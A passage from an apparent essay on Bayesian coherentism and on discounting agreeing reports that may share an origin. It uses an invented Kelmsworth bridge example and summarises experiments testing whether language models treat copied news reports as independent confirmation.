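Bovens and Hartmann proved a theorem about this dependence. Imagine two more files about Kelmsworth, with three documents in each. In the flood file, one document reports that the flood carried away the bridge, another reports the same of the mill, and the third of the boathouse. In the funding file, one reports that the county paid for the new bridge, another that the railway company did, and the third that a public appeal did. Each of the six documents has a different author, and the authors worked separately.

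The weights below are the ones that Bovens and Hartmann use, though the story is invented.

| Prior probability that | Flood file | Funding file |
|---|---|---|
| all three claims are true | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| exactly one is false | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| exactly two are false | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| all three are false | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The claims in the flood file tend to be true or false together, since a bad flood destroys several things and a mild one destroys nothing. In the funding file, one payer was usually enough. Both files start with the same 5% chance of being entirely true.

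If each report has a likelihood ratio of 10, so that *x* is 0.1, the formula gives

$$\text{flood: }\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.03+0.001+0.00055}\approx 0.61$$

$$\text{funding: }\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.02+0.007+0.00005}\approx 0.65$$

The next table repeats the calculation for weaker sources.

| Likelihood ratio of each report | *x* | Flood file | Funding file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 61% | 65% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 42% | 42% |
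| 2 | 0.5 | 17% | 15% |

The ranking of the two files reverses as their sources become less reliable. Two good sources are seldom both wrong, so the main danger is a single false claim, which is more likely in the flood file (0.30 against 0.20). With poor sources, double errors are common enough to matter, and two false claims are much more likely in the funding file (0.70 against 0.10).

The funding file should rank higher when the sources are good, and the flood file when they are poor. A score calculated only from the claims and their prior probabilities does not depend on the sources, so it ranks the files the same way in both cases and must be wrong in one. The overlap measure gives 0.11 for the flood file and 0.05 for the funding file. Shogenji's measure gives 2.2 and 0.69, if we spread each weight evenly over the three claims. Both favour the flood file, as most people would, and so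 mislead a reader whose sources are good.

The flood file is equally coherent in the top and bottom rows of the table, but its probability is 61% in the top row and 17% in the bottom. This also counts against a stronger view of Lewis's, that a reader need only know that the reports have some credibility, not how much, because enough coherence would make up for the ignorance. He wrote that their initial credibility "does not need to be assigned" (quoted by Olsson).

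No reversal occurs when each file has only two claims and the joint priors are equal. Bovens and Hartmann show that one can occur with three claims, and they extend the construction to larger sets. They compare their theorem to Kenneth Arrow's result in voting theory, where a few conditions that each look reasonable cannot all hold. They would give up the condition that one can always say which of two sets is more coherent. On their view, some sets cannot be compared, but coherence remains a guide to truth among those that can.

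This partial ranking leaves out some easy cases. *On the alleged impossibility of coherence* (Meijs and Douven, 2007) compares two sets of claims with the same joint prior. In one, a bird is black, is a crow and has a lifelong mate. In the other, a chair is brown, electrons are negatively charged and today is Thursday. The claims about the crow are clearly more coherent, but at some levels of reliability the unrelated claims are more probable. Replying to earlier examples by the same critics, Bovens and Hartmann (2005), in *Coherence and the Role of Specificity*, conceded that their criterion sometimes can't rank sets that people can rank intuitively. They compared it to a standard test for income inequality, which also leaves some distributions unranked. That is a reasonable defence of a theory of coherence, but a reader with a pile of documents would often get no answer from the criterion.

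### Olsson's theorem

Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, proved a separate result about a much simpler situation, in which two independent witnesses say the same thing. As in Olsson's model from the previous section, a witness is either perfectly reliable or useless, and a useless witness asserts a claim with a probability equal to its prior. Here, however, each witness separately has a probability *r* of being reliable. If the claim has a prior of *h*, its probability after both witnesses have asserted it is

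$$P(A\mid E_1,E_2)=\frac{\left(h+r(1-h)\right)^2}{h+r^2(1-h)}.$$

After witnesses agree on each of two claims, the claim that started out less probable can end up more probable than the other. Useless witnesses seldom hit on the same improbable claim, so agreement on one suggests that the witnesses are reliable. The formula gives the following results for an unusual claim and a more ordinary one.

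| Chance that each witness is reliable | Claim with a prior of 1% | Claim with a prior of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 33% |
| 1% | 4% | 12% |

Agreement on the unusual claim matters more than the claim's low initial probability if reliable witnesses are fairly common, but less if they are very rare. The final probability falls as *h* increases up to *r*/(1 + *r*) and rises after that. Because this turning point depends on *r*, Olsson could always choose a value of *r* at which a given way of scoring these cases ranks them in the wrong order. His theorem is that no measure that gives different scores to different cases of this kind is truth-conducive.

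Olsson's theorem rests on different assumptions from Bovens and Hartmann's. Olsson lets the witnesses' agreement change how reliable they seem, whereas Bovens and Hartmann fix their reliability in advance. He also uses two statements of one claim instead of three different claims, and he lets the claim's prior probability vary between the cases he compares, which Bovens and Hartmann do not allow. He concludes that neither theorem implies the other.

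Olsson's theorem does not apply to the overlap measure because the measure gives every case of complete agreement a score of 1. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish the 4% in his setting from the 60%. Olsson had already found another problem with it. Suppose two people see a die rolled and both report a one. At another roll, 99 people report a one and a hundredth reports "a one or a two." The overlap falls from 1 to 0.5, but anyone would be more confident that the second roll was a one.

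### What to hold equal

Many of the replies concern the phrase "other things being equal." Everyone agrees that the sets being compared should have equally good sources, since otherwise a rambling but honest witness would count as a counterexample. The dispute is about what else to hold fixed.

A defender might not need to hold anything else fixed. Meijs and Douven point out that a measure could give the flood and funding files the same coherence score. Their definition of truth-conduciveness covers only sets that differ in coherence, so a tie cannot violate it. Olsson makes the same point about Bovens and Hartmann's proof. The point is logically valid, but it is hard to believe that the two files are equally coherent. A reader who accepted the tie would also get no guidance from the measure in just the cases where the answer depends on the quality of the sources.

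Meijs and Douven also suggest holding fixed the prior of each individual claim, instead of the prior that all are true. This condition excludes Bovens and Hartmann's example, because the weights imply an average of 0.85 true claims in the flood file and 1.25 in the funding file, so the individual priors cannot match. Meijs and Douven knew of no counterexample that met their condition, but they did not claim to have ruled one out.

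Suppose the weights are changed to (0.10, 0.30, 0, 0.60) for the flood file and (0.05, 0.05, 0.65, 0.25) for the funding file, again spread evenly. All six claims then have a prior of 30%. The flood file is more coherent on both the overlap and the Shogenji measures, and in the funding file the truth of any one claim makes each of the others less likely. But if each report has a likelihood ratio of 10, the funding file is more likely to be entirely true, at 81% compared with 77% for the flood file. With a likelihood ratio of 2, the flood file is more likely to be entirely true, at 31% compared with 19%.

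Meijs and Douven anticipated that a defender might have to add further conditions. Schupbach (2008), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, found a set of conditions that works for Shogenji's measure. With independent sources, Bayes' rule says that

$$P(A_1,\dots,A_n\mid E_1,\dots,E_n)=\frac{P(A_1,\dots,A_n)\times P(E_1\mid A_1)\cdots P(E_n\mid A_n)}{P(E_1,\dots,E_n)}.$$

Schupbach holds three things fixed: the rates at which the sources report true claims, the probability of receiving all the reports, and the product of the claims' individual priors. Only *P*(*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ) can then vary on the right-hand side. This is also the numerator of Shogenji's measure, and the denominator is the product of the priors, which is fixed. Coherence and the probability that the claims are true must therefore rise and fall together.

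Stefan Schubert objected that these conditions prevent coherence from varying. In *The Possibility of Coherentism and the Stringency of Ceteris Paribus Conditions*, Schupbach (2015) gave examples in which it does vary and noted that Schubert had argued from a single case. Olsson objected that we should hold fixed only factors that are completely separable from coherence, and that the product of the priors is not separable because it is part of the coherence measure. Schupbach replied that this rule would ruin ordinary research. For example, researchers studying whether diet causes lung cancer have to control for smoking, even though smoking affects what people eat.

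Schupbach seems to have the stronger argument in both exchanges, but the result is of little use to someone judging a set of documents. To hold the probability of receiving all the reports fixed, the reader has to know how likely these documents were to be received, including if some of the claims are false. A reader who knows that can apply Bayes' rule directly and doesn't need a coherence score.

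In *Weak bayesian coherentism* (2007), Huemer argues that a coherentist can reject the assumptions behind the theorems. The previous section discussed his weaker reading of independence. In 2011 he also questioned the assumption that coherence depends only on what the reports say. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, coherentists who dropped this assumption would have to give up one of their clearest intuitions. Readers could also no longer work out the score from the text, which was its whole attraction.

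Meijs and Douven suggest that people may judge coherence first and base their probabilities partly on that judgment. They cite an experiment in which over 80% of respondents rated "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller." The longer description cannot be more probable, but it fitted what respondents knew about Linda. Meijs and Douven think that sets of claims that people find coherent might nevertheless tend to be true, given the kind of creatures we are and the world we live in, but they leave this as an open empirical question. Even if this tendency exists, it would offer little protection against documents written to seem coherent.

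### Coherence as a rule of thumb

A coherence measure that sometimes fails might still be right most of the time. Angere (2007), in *The defeasible nature of coherentist justification*, argues that coherence can indicate probability without being an infallible guide to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Angere's computer simulations show that, for nearly all the established measures, higher coherence usually comes with higher probability. Angere (2008), in *Coherence as a heuristic*, treats the measures as rules of thumb for someone with only partial knowledge of the probabilities. That description fits the reader of five web pages fairly well. Hartmann and Trpin's *Why Coherence Matters* (2023) reports that their new measure tracks the truth better than its rivals.

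This is probably the most useful of the replies for ordinary reading. But a claim about most cases depends on where the cases come from, and a reader's documents may come from somewhere else. Trpin and Justin (2025), in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, simulated agents, some of which treated a drop in coherence as a warning that something had gone wrong with the evidence. This often made their beliefs more accurate when the evidence was noisy, but it tended to mislead them when the evidence was systematically biased.

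In the Kelmsworth file, the document that disagrees with the rest is probably the mistaken one if the writers were honest and made scattered mistakes. But if four documents repeat a hoax and the fifth comes from someone who checked the county archive, a reader who distrusts the fifth discards the only good evidence.

A contradiction still shows that something in the documents is wrong, even when the reader knows nothing about who wrote them. A lack of contradictions is much less informative, because people who invent documents carefully avoid them too.

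According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Roche proved a weaker but positive result, that assuming a set is coherent implies some increase in the probability that any given member is true. The increase may be small, and Roche did not think it should give coherentists much comfort. A reader could use the result to justify leaning slightly towards a coherent story, but not to decide how far to lean.

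### Coherence as a sign of reliable sources

Perhaps coherence is evidence about the claims only because it is evidence about how reliable their sources are. Olsson and Schubert explored this idea in 2007. They called a measure of coherence reliability-conducive if more coherence implies a higher probability that the sources are reliable, and found that some measures have this property in at least one standard kind of case.

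The two witnesses in Olsson's theorem illustrate this. Suppose each starts with a 10% chance of being reliable. If they agree on a claim with a prior of 10%, that chance rises to 17%. If the claim's prior is 1%, the chance rises to 55%. Whatever the starting chance, agreement on a less probable claim is better evidence of reliability. Shogenji's score for this pair is 1/*h*, so it always ranks such cases correctly by how strongly they support reliability, but it cannot always rank them correctly by the probability that the claim is true.

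Schubert later proved that no coherence measure is reliability-conducive in general. The cases where coherence does indicate reliability also depend on the witnesses being independent, since copying would explain their agreement just as well. Striking agreement among documents is therefore a reason to look into their sources, since it suggests that the sources are either reliable or connected.

Gregory Wheeler would also move the discussion from truth to reliability. His main objection to the theorems is that they assume independent witnesses. That assumption limits what the theorems rule out, but this does not justify a score based on contents, because witnesses who are connected in very different ways can report the same contents.

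Lydia McGrew goes further, arguing that philosophers should ask how well the evidence as a whole supports some hypothesis, rather than how well the contents of reports fit one another. The hypothesis need not be that every report is true. McGrew counts a set of evidence as coherent for a hypothesis if the set raises the hypothesis's probability and every member contributes to that effect, so coherence in this sense is truth-conducive almost by definition.

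McGrew's proposal preserves the sensible part of treating agreement as evidence. A museum page and an engineer's study can jointly support the claim that the bridge collapsed even if they get the death toll wrong. But to judge whether the Kelmsworth documents are coherent in her sense, the reader has to estimate how likely they would be to exist if the bridge had never fallen, and that depends on whether five people wrote them or one.

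## How much to discount when documents may share an origin

Five agreeing documents raised the probability of the Kelmsworth collapse to 78%, but only for a reader who was sure that five people had written them separately. Few readers of anonymous web pages can be that sure. Let *s* be the reader's probability, before comparing the documents, that one author wrote all of them under different names. Such an author publishes the whole set or nothing, so the set counts as a single report. In that case, the reader had an 80% chance of finding the set if the bridge fell and a 40% chance if it did not. With probability 1 − *s*, the authors worked separately and the earlier calculation applies.

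The likelihoods for *n* agreeing documents are weighted averages of these two cases:

$$P(E_1,\dots,E_n\mid A)=(1-s)\times 0.8^n+s\times 0.8$$

$$P(E_1,\dots,E_n\mid \neg A)=(1-s)\times 0.4^n+s\times 0.4$$

With five documents and an *s* of 10%, these come to 0.375 and 0.049. The likelihood ratio is therefore 7.6 instead of 32, and the probability that the bridge fell is 46%.

| Chance of a common author beforehand | Chance of a common author once all five agree | Probability that the bridge fell |
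|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 78% |
| 1% | 10% | 72% |
| 10% | 54% | 46% |
| 50% | 91% | 23% |
| 100% | 100% | 18% |

A small doubt about whether the documents have separate authors matters this much because, if the bridge had stood, five separate authors would all have reported a collapse only about 1% of the time, while a single author would have done so 40% of the time. Even if a common author is unlikely, that possibility can account for most of the probability that the documents agree and are wrong.

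The middle column shows that agreement also raises the probability that the documents share an author. A reader who initially puts that probability at 10% should raise it to 54% after learning only that the documents agree.

These figures also assume that the common author pays some attention to the facts. Suppose instead that the documents came either from five separate authors or from one hoaxer who was certain to post them whether or not the bridge collapsed. A 10% suspicion of the hoaxer then lowers the probability of the collapse to 29%.

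### When more agreement lowers confidence

If there is any chance that the documents share an author, adding more documents that agree will eventually stop raising the probability of the collapse and start lowering it.

| Agreeing documents | *s* = 0% | *s* = 1% | *s* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 47% | 46% | 38% |
| 5 | 78% | 72% | 46% |
| 7 | 93% | 81% | 42% |
| 10 | 99% | 76% | 33% |
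| 20 | over 99.9% | 35% | 20% |

If the bridge fell, each of ten separate authors had a 20% chance of not mentioning it, so all ten would have reported it only 11% of the time. A single author writing all ten documents would have reported it in every one 80% of the time. As more documents report the collapse and none omit it, a common author becomes a more likely explanation, and the probability of the collapse falls back towards 18%, the probability given one report.

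The decline depends on the reader knowing that ten pages could have mentioned the collapse and all ten did. If a search tool returns only pages that assert a collapse, and the web is large enough to contain ten of them whether or not the bridge collapsed, their agreement is weak evidence about both the bridge and the author.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern wherever a rare hidden fault can make every observation agree. For a police line-up, for example, they assumed, based on experiments with staged crimes, that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They then added a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, so that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If the probability of guilt starts at 50%, it never reaches 95%,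 however many witnesses agree, and it begins to fall after the third. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

Gunn and colleagues connect this result with a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, under which a defendant went free if all 23 judges voted to convict. The Talmud's reason is procedural, since sentencing must wait a day in case new points for the defence turn up. But Gunn and colleagues show that, in a model with plausible error rates, requiring at least one dissenter makes a conviction more likely to be correct. They acknowledge that real judges talked to one another, so readers should not take the exact curve seriously.

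Gunn and colleagues' example from cryptography shows that repeating a check cannot remove a fault that affects every repetition. A standard test for prime numbers catches a non-prime at least three times out of four, so the chance that 64 runs all miss one should be at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. However, a single memory error could make the program accept every number, however many times it runs the test. They put the chance of such an error at about 2.6 in ten trillion over a month, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the risk calculated from the test alone.

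If the fault weakens the observations without making them worthless, confidence falls as the fault becomes apparent, then rises again as the weak evidence accumulates. For Kelmsworth, this would be like discovering that the five authors shared an overbearing editor but had each done some research. Confidence never recovers in this way when a single author wrote the whole set.

### Authors who aim at coherence

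So far the calculation has used only the documents' shared claim that the bridge fell. Their agreement on details is also evidence about who wrote them, and it can raise or lower confidence in that claim. Someone who invents five documents can remove every contradiction before publishing. Five honest authors who have never met will disagree in places, because some of them will misremember details such as the death toll and they can't compare drafts to correct the differences.

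The percentages in the next table are invented for illustration. The reader starts out 90% sure that a set of documents is honest and then checks whether it is fully consistent.

| | Honest sets that are consistent | Fabricated sets that are consistent | Chance of honesty if consistent | Chance of honesty if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful fabricators | 60% | 95% | 85% | 99% |
| Careless fabricators | 90% | 50% | 94% | 64% |

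When fabricators are careful, consistency counts against honesty, with a likelihood ratio of 60/95, or about 0.63. When they are careless, it counts in favour, with a ratio of 90/50, or 1.8. Consistency counts for or against the collapse in the same way, provided that honest documents are better evidence of a collapse than fabricated ones. (Someone could fabricate documents about an event that really happened.)

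A reader cannot tell from the file which row applies, because that depends on how carefully fabricators work and how often honest writers on this subject make mistakes. The right row can also change once fabricators learn what readers look for. If readers distrust perfect agreement, a fabricator can change fourteen deaths to thirteen in one document, and small discrepancies then stop being a sign of honesty. Bara's theorem that reports alone do not reveal their origin implies that no way of reading the text will always solve this problem.

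Some contradictions are still strong evidence of forgery. Suppose the museum page reproduces a letter dated April 1911 that mentions a cinema built in 1924. Suppose also, again only for illustration, that such an anachronism appears in one honest set in a thousand and one fabricated set in five. A reader who initially puts the chance of forgery at 10% should raise it to 96% after finding the anachronism. If the reader looks for one and finds none, the estimate should fall only to 8%, because four forgeries in five don't contain one either. If the forger is known to check dates, finding none shouldn't lower the estimate at all.

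Small discrepancies can still be a sign of honesty. Honest writers often get a death toll wrong, but they can hardly mention a cinema thirteen years before anyone built it. An error's value as evidence depends on how often honest and dishonest authors make that kind of mistake.

### Partly dependent reports

One author writing under five names is an extreme case. More often, several people write separately but share some of their errors, perhaps because they used the same maps or trusted the same expert. Statisticians describe this overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

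Suppose that *k* reports each estimate some quantity, that each has an error variance of *v*, and that every pair of errors has the correlation ρ. The error variance of their average is

$$\frac{v\,[1+(k-1)\rho]}{k}.$$

For independent reports, it would be *v* divided by the number of reports. The *k* dependent reports are therefore worth as much as this number of independent ones:

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

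Bara traces the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. In Bara's version, ρ is the share of each report's error variance that comes from the common source. Bara measured a ρ of 0.33 for a small language model that wrote repeated reports on the same memo. At that value, five reports count as 2.2 independent ones, and 32 count as 2.8. As the number of reports *k* grows, the total approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, or about 3.

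If the five Kelmsworth documents are worth 2.2 independent ones, they would multiply the odds by about 4.5, giving the collapse a probability of 33%. This conversion is rough because the formula is exact for numerical estimates with equal, normally distributed and equally correlated errors, while the documents make a yes-or-no claim. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated exact values for a yes-or-no case in which three reports from one source all agree and each is right 65% of the time.

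| Correlation between reports | Worth of three reports by the formula | Exact worth when all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The formula slightly overstates the evidence in the middle of the range, but it is close enough for a reader who can only guess at ρ. The popular rule of counting each source once agrees with the exact values in the bottom row, where the reports are copies, but not in the top row. There, the three reports name the same source but make unrelated errors, so counting them once discards two-thirds of the evidence.

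Under this formula, another agreeing report never lowers confidence, but the tenth Kelmsworth document did lower it. The formula treats the amount of dependence between reports as known. When the reader is unsure how dependent the reports are, unanimity becomes suspicious because it is evidence that they are more dependent than the reader had thought.

### Jurors who see the same evidence

People can reason separately and carefully and still rely on the same underlying evidence. The classical result on group judgment, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, doesn't cover this case because it assumes that jurors' votes are independent once the truth is fixed. If each juror is also more likely than not to vote correctly, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows.

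Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that real juries do not meet the independence condition. If you learned that a defendant was guilty and that the first ten jurors had all voted "not guilty," you would conclude that the evidence in court was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to get it wrong too. In their model, the truth affects the votes only through the shared evidence, and the votes are independent only once that evidence is fixed.

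Dietrich and List imagine an observer who interprets the evidence ideally, and they assume that each juror is more likely than not to agree with this observer. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to agree with the observer, but the ideal interpretation is wrong whenever the evidence is misleading. If the wind carries an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, for example, a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. In earlier models of dependence, jurors influenced one another, which usually slowed the majority's approach to certain correctness without preventing it. In Dietrich and List's model, the probability that the majority is correct approaches a limit below certainty, because the evidence may be misleading.

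The model fits a version of the Kelmsworth file in which five historians have all read the town archive and nothing else. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the archive points to a collapse if the bridge fell, and a 40% chance if it did not. With a prior of *r*, the probability of the collapse after a unanimous verdict from a very large number of historians approaches

$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-r}{r}\times\frac{0.4}{0.8}},$$

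which is 18% when *r* is 10%. That is what the archive would be worth to someone who read it perfectly. If each historian has a 70% chance of reading it correctly, one historian's verdict raises the probability to 13%, three to 17% and five to 18%. The later historians correct one another's misreadings, which is useful, but they can't correct the archive.

For the same reason, Dietrich and List conclude that even a unanimous jury of ten million could never convict some defendants beyond reasonable doubt. If the evidence, ideally interpreted, supports guilt with a probability of only 90%, and the law requires 95%, the size of the jury makes no difference.

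### Followers and copyists

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether it is reasonable to side with the larger group. His main counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, because they hold the same beliefs, but a thousand followers add no evidence to what the guru has already said.

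Goldman's proof covers more than blind obedience. Let *E*₁ be the guru's assertion of *A* and *E*₂ the follower's. The follower adds nothing if

$$P(E_2\mid E_1,A)=P(E_2\mid E_1,\neg A).$$

A blind follower repeats the claim with probability 1, whether it is true or false. The probability could also be 80% or 40%. As long as it is the same in both cases, the second report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. For the second report to add evidence, the follower must be more likely to repeat the claim when it is true, which is the condition Huemer later used in defending coherentism.

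The second person can meet Goldman's condition in two ways. They might have a separate route to the facts, as another eyewitness would, or they might start from the first person's view and examine it critically enough to have a chance of rejecting it if it were false. Suppose an archivist checks the county register before repeating the newspaper's story about the bridge, and would always repeat a true story but reject a false one half the time. The repetition then has a likelihood ratio of 2, the same as a wholly separate document.

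Goldman concludes that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one. Five copies of a single report that the bridge fell would only double the odds that it fell, while two separate reports of equal quality that it stood would divide those odds by 4.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general, that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption and that its examples are unconvincing. Coady gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. The algebra is sound, but real followers may not fit it, because people usually choose whom to follow, and some choose well.

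To see how much this matters, suppose the reader doesn't know whether the Kelmsworth newspaper is careful or careless, and thinks each equally likely. If the bridge collapsed, either kind would report it 80% of the time. If it didn't, a careful newspaper would still report a collapse 10% of the time and a careless one 70%, which averages to the usual 40%. The museum's curator never investigates the bridge but knows something about newspapers, and copies 90% of the stories in careful ones and 30% of those in careless ones.

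The article alone raises the probability of the collapse to 18%, as before. Once the reader learns that the curator copied it, the probability rises to 26%, and a second curator with the same habits would raise it to 36%. So copying can add evidence even when the copyist knows nothing about the event. But the probability cannot exceed 47% however many such curators copy the article, because 47% is the probability if the newspaper were known to be careful. If the curators preferred the dramatic stories that careless newspapers print, each copy would lower the probability instead.

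Goldman's condition gives the right answer here. Once the article has been published, the curator is more likely to copy it if the bridge fell (60%) than if it did not (37.5%), because a true story is more likely to have come from a careful newspaper. Coady's objection therefore works best against a reader who assumes that every copyist is a non-discriminating reflector, which this curator is not.

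Jennifer Lackey, another epistemologist, went further in 2013 and argued that dependent beliefs can add evidence, whatever "dependent" is taken to mean. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett (2019) sets out Lackey's argument using an exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad checked the answer, or first considered whether Beth was good at logic, his agreement is some evidence that she is right. If he merely parroted her, Lackey agrees that he adds nothing, but she attributes this to his irrationality. That irrationality means he is not Beth's equal as a thinker, and Lackey's claim concerned only equals.

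Lackey is right that partly dependent sources can still provide new evidence. Alves and Posselt illustrate her point in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* with two specialists who separately read the same new book and accept its thesis, each drawing on their own expertise.

Barnett replies with a case of complete dependence in which everyone is rational. Millions of people judge the sex of chickens by the same method, which is right 90% of the time and which nobody misapplies. They all look at one chicken and call it male. You should be 90% confident that they are right, just as you would be if only one of them had told you. They are equally rational and accurate, and they may never have met, so neither irrationality nor copying explains why it doesn't matter how many of them there are.

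Barnett's explanation is that you could have predicted their agreement. One person's belief depends completely on another's if, before learning what either concluded, you could be certain of the dependent belief given the other. The same test applies to a copyist who vets sources. If you don't yet know what Chad thinks of Beth, his copying her is informative. If you already know that he considers her reliable, you have counted his judgment, and the copying adds nothing.

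A copyist may add no evidence even when his answers are unpredictable. In Barnett's example, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Chad is right more often than not, but anyone who has already seen Beth's answer learns only about the die from his. Goldman's test detects this case because Chad matches Beth five times out of six whether or not she is right.

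All of these tests require information about how a report was produced, and a reader often has none. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, we may assume that experts' opinions are independent given the truth, and so may count experts. Goldman rejected this default because people who work in the same field are so often influenced by the same third party. For the Kelmsworth file, Pollock's default sets *s* to zero, which gives 78%. A reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that one person wrote everything should be at 46%.

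## Testing how language models count agreeing documents

An experiment is needed to find out whether a language model treats five agreeing documents as the work of five separate authors or allows for the possibility that they share an author. Several things can spoil such an experiment.

The model may have already learned in training whether the claim is true. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions from public datasets along with supporting, misleading and irrelevant text. GPT-4o answered 94% of the trivia questions correctly without any text. Misleading text lowered its average stated confidence on them only from 92% to 87%. The drop may have been small because GPT-4o treated the text as unreliable, or just because it had learned the answers in training.

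Most later experimenters have therefore used invented people, products or events. But according to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), models adopt a source's wrong answer more often when they already find it plausible, so tests that use inventions may understate how often models accept familiar-sounding falsehoods.

Experiments also have to vary the number of reports and the number of evidence roots separately. Adding reports that trace back to an existing root tests for double counting. Adding a root while keeping the number of reports fixed tests whether real corroboration raises the model's confidence.

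A complete test also needs a reference answer, ideally the probability that Bayes' rule gives, but few experiments have one. Without it, an experiment can show that a copied report changed the model's confidence when it should not have, but not how much an independent report should have changed it.

### Copies as confirmation

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) asked four models to read news reports of a claim, all from invented outlets, and judge the claim "True" or "False." The 320 claims came in four groups of 80: lies about invented people, truths about invented people, lies about well-known facts, and legitimate updates to well-known facts. Two of the models, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and phi4 (14 billion), are small enough to run on a local computer. The others were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

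Without any reports, each judge accepted at most 1% of the lies about invented people. The table shows the share each judge accepted after reading reports.

| Reports in the context | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical, from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical, from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
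| Three in different words, from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical, with a note that all reprint one wire story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Ten identical, from ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |

Adding two extra copies of a report made the small judges change their answers to "True" on most of the 80 false claims (52 for Llama 3.2 and 55 for phi4). Neither changed any answer the other way. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost every claim after one report, so its acceptance rate could not rise much. The rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro was not statistically significant.

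Acceptance rates can exaggerate a change in confidence, especially when the claims are as alike as these 80. A reprint can also provide weak evidence, like the museum curator's copy in the previous section. But when Metales and colleagues repeated part of the test with "Unsure" as a third option, phi4 still answered "True" for 33% of claims after one report and 96% after three copies. Nearly all of the difference came from claims for which it had first answered "Unsure".

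Much of the effect came from the names of the outlets. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the lies when all three copies came from one outlet, so the effect on it depended entirely on the apparent number of publishers. Both the repetition and the names affected phi4. A forger can make up outlet names as easily as stories, so neither model's response offers much protection.

Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to wording instead. It accepted 76% of the lies after three identical reports and all of them after three reports in different words. Trusting identical reports less seems sensible, since identical text is an obvious sign of copying. But nothing in the prompt showed that the reworded reports had separate origins, and anyone with a language model can produce three rewordings in a few seconds. With reworded reports, the model still made the mistake of Wittgenstein's newspaper buyer, treating copies as independent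 confirmation.

The note about the wire story should have made each judge answer as it did for a single report, but it made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected. It rejected every lie that carried the note, although it had accepted 64% of them after one unlabelled report, and it also rejected every truth about an invented person that carried the note. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story, although the note only gave the number of sources. A false note that the copies were independent reports had no significant effect on any judge. As Metales and colleagues point out, this asymmetry is safe against lies, but a mistaken note about shared origin would block true news.

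When the three identical false reports carried the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News, phi4's acceptance of them fell from 90% to 55%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 76% to 50%. Rival agencies seldom publish identical text, so a careful reader would also be less likely to accept these reports.

The bottom row of the table probably bears only a superficial resemblance to the curves in the previous section, where more unanimous reports eventually lowered confidence. Llama 3.2 also dropped, to 40%, when the experimenters padded three copies with seven unrelated reports, so the length of the prompt may explain its result. The same padding left phi4 at 93%, so length does not explain its fall to 50%. Some of phi4's answers to ten copies ran out of space before reaching a verdict, but excluding them raises the figure only to 61%. phi4 may have treated ten identical reports as suspicious, though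 it is then odd that an explicit statement of their common origin had so little effect.

In every condition, the judges accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rate. They had only the reports to distinguish the two, and the reports looked the same in both cases. A verdict of "True" therefore reflected how many reports the judge had seen and how they looked. Its likelihood ratio was about 1, so it gave the user almost no evidence about whether the claim was true.

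Existing knowledge gave some protection against lies, but it also kept out most legitimate updates. With three copies of a claim in its context, phi4 accepted 24% of the lies about well-known facts and 20% of the legitimate updates, up from 7% and 5% when the claim appeared alone.

### Repetition against reputation

The outlets in that experiment had no reputations. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether models still favor a reputable source when the opposing claim is repeated. They gave 13 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, pairs of small tables about a fictional person, building or product. The two tables disagreed about one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between them. The researchers measured how the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to different sources.

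The models ranked sources by credibility in largely the same order, with government agencies first and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual.

Schuster and colleagues then set one government agency against social media and gave social media some extra support, in three different ways.

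| How the social media version appeared | Average change in the models' preference |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 34 points |
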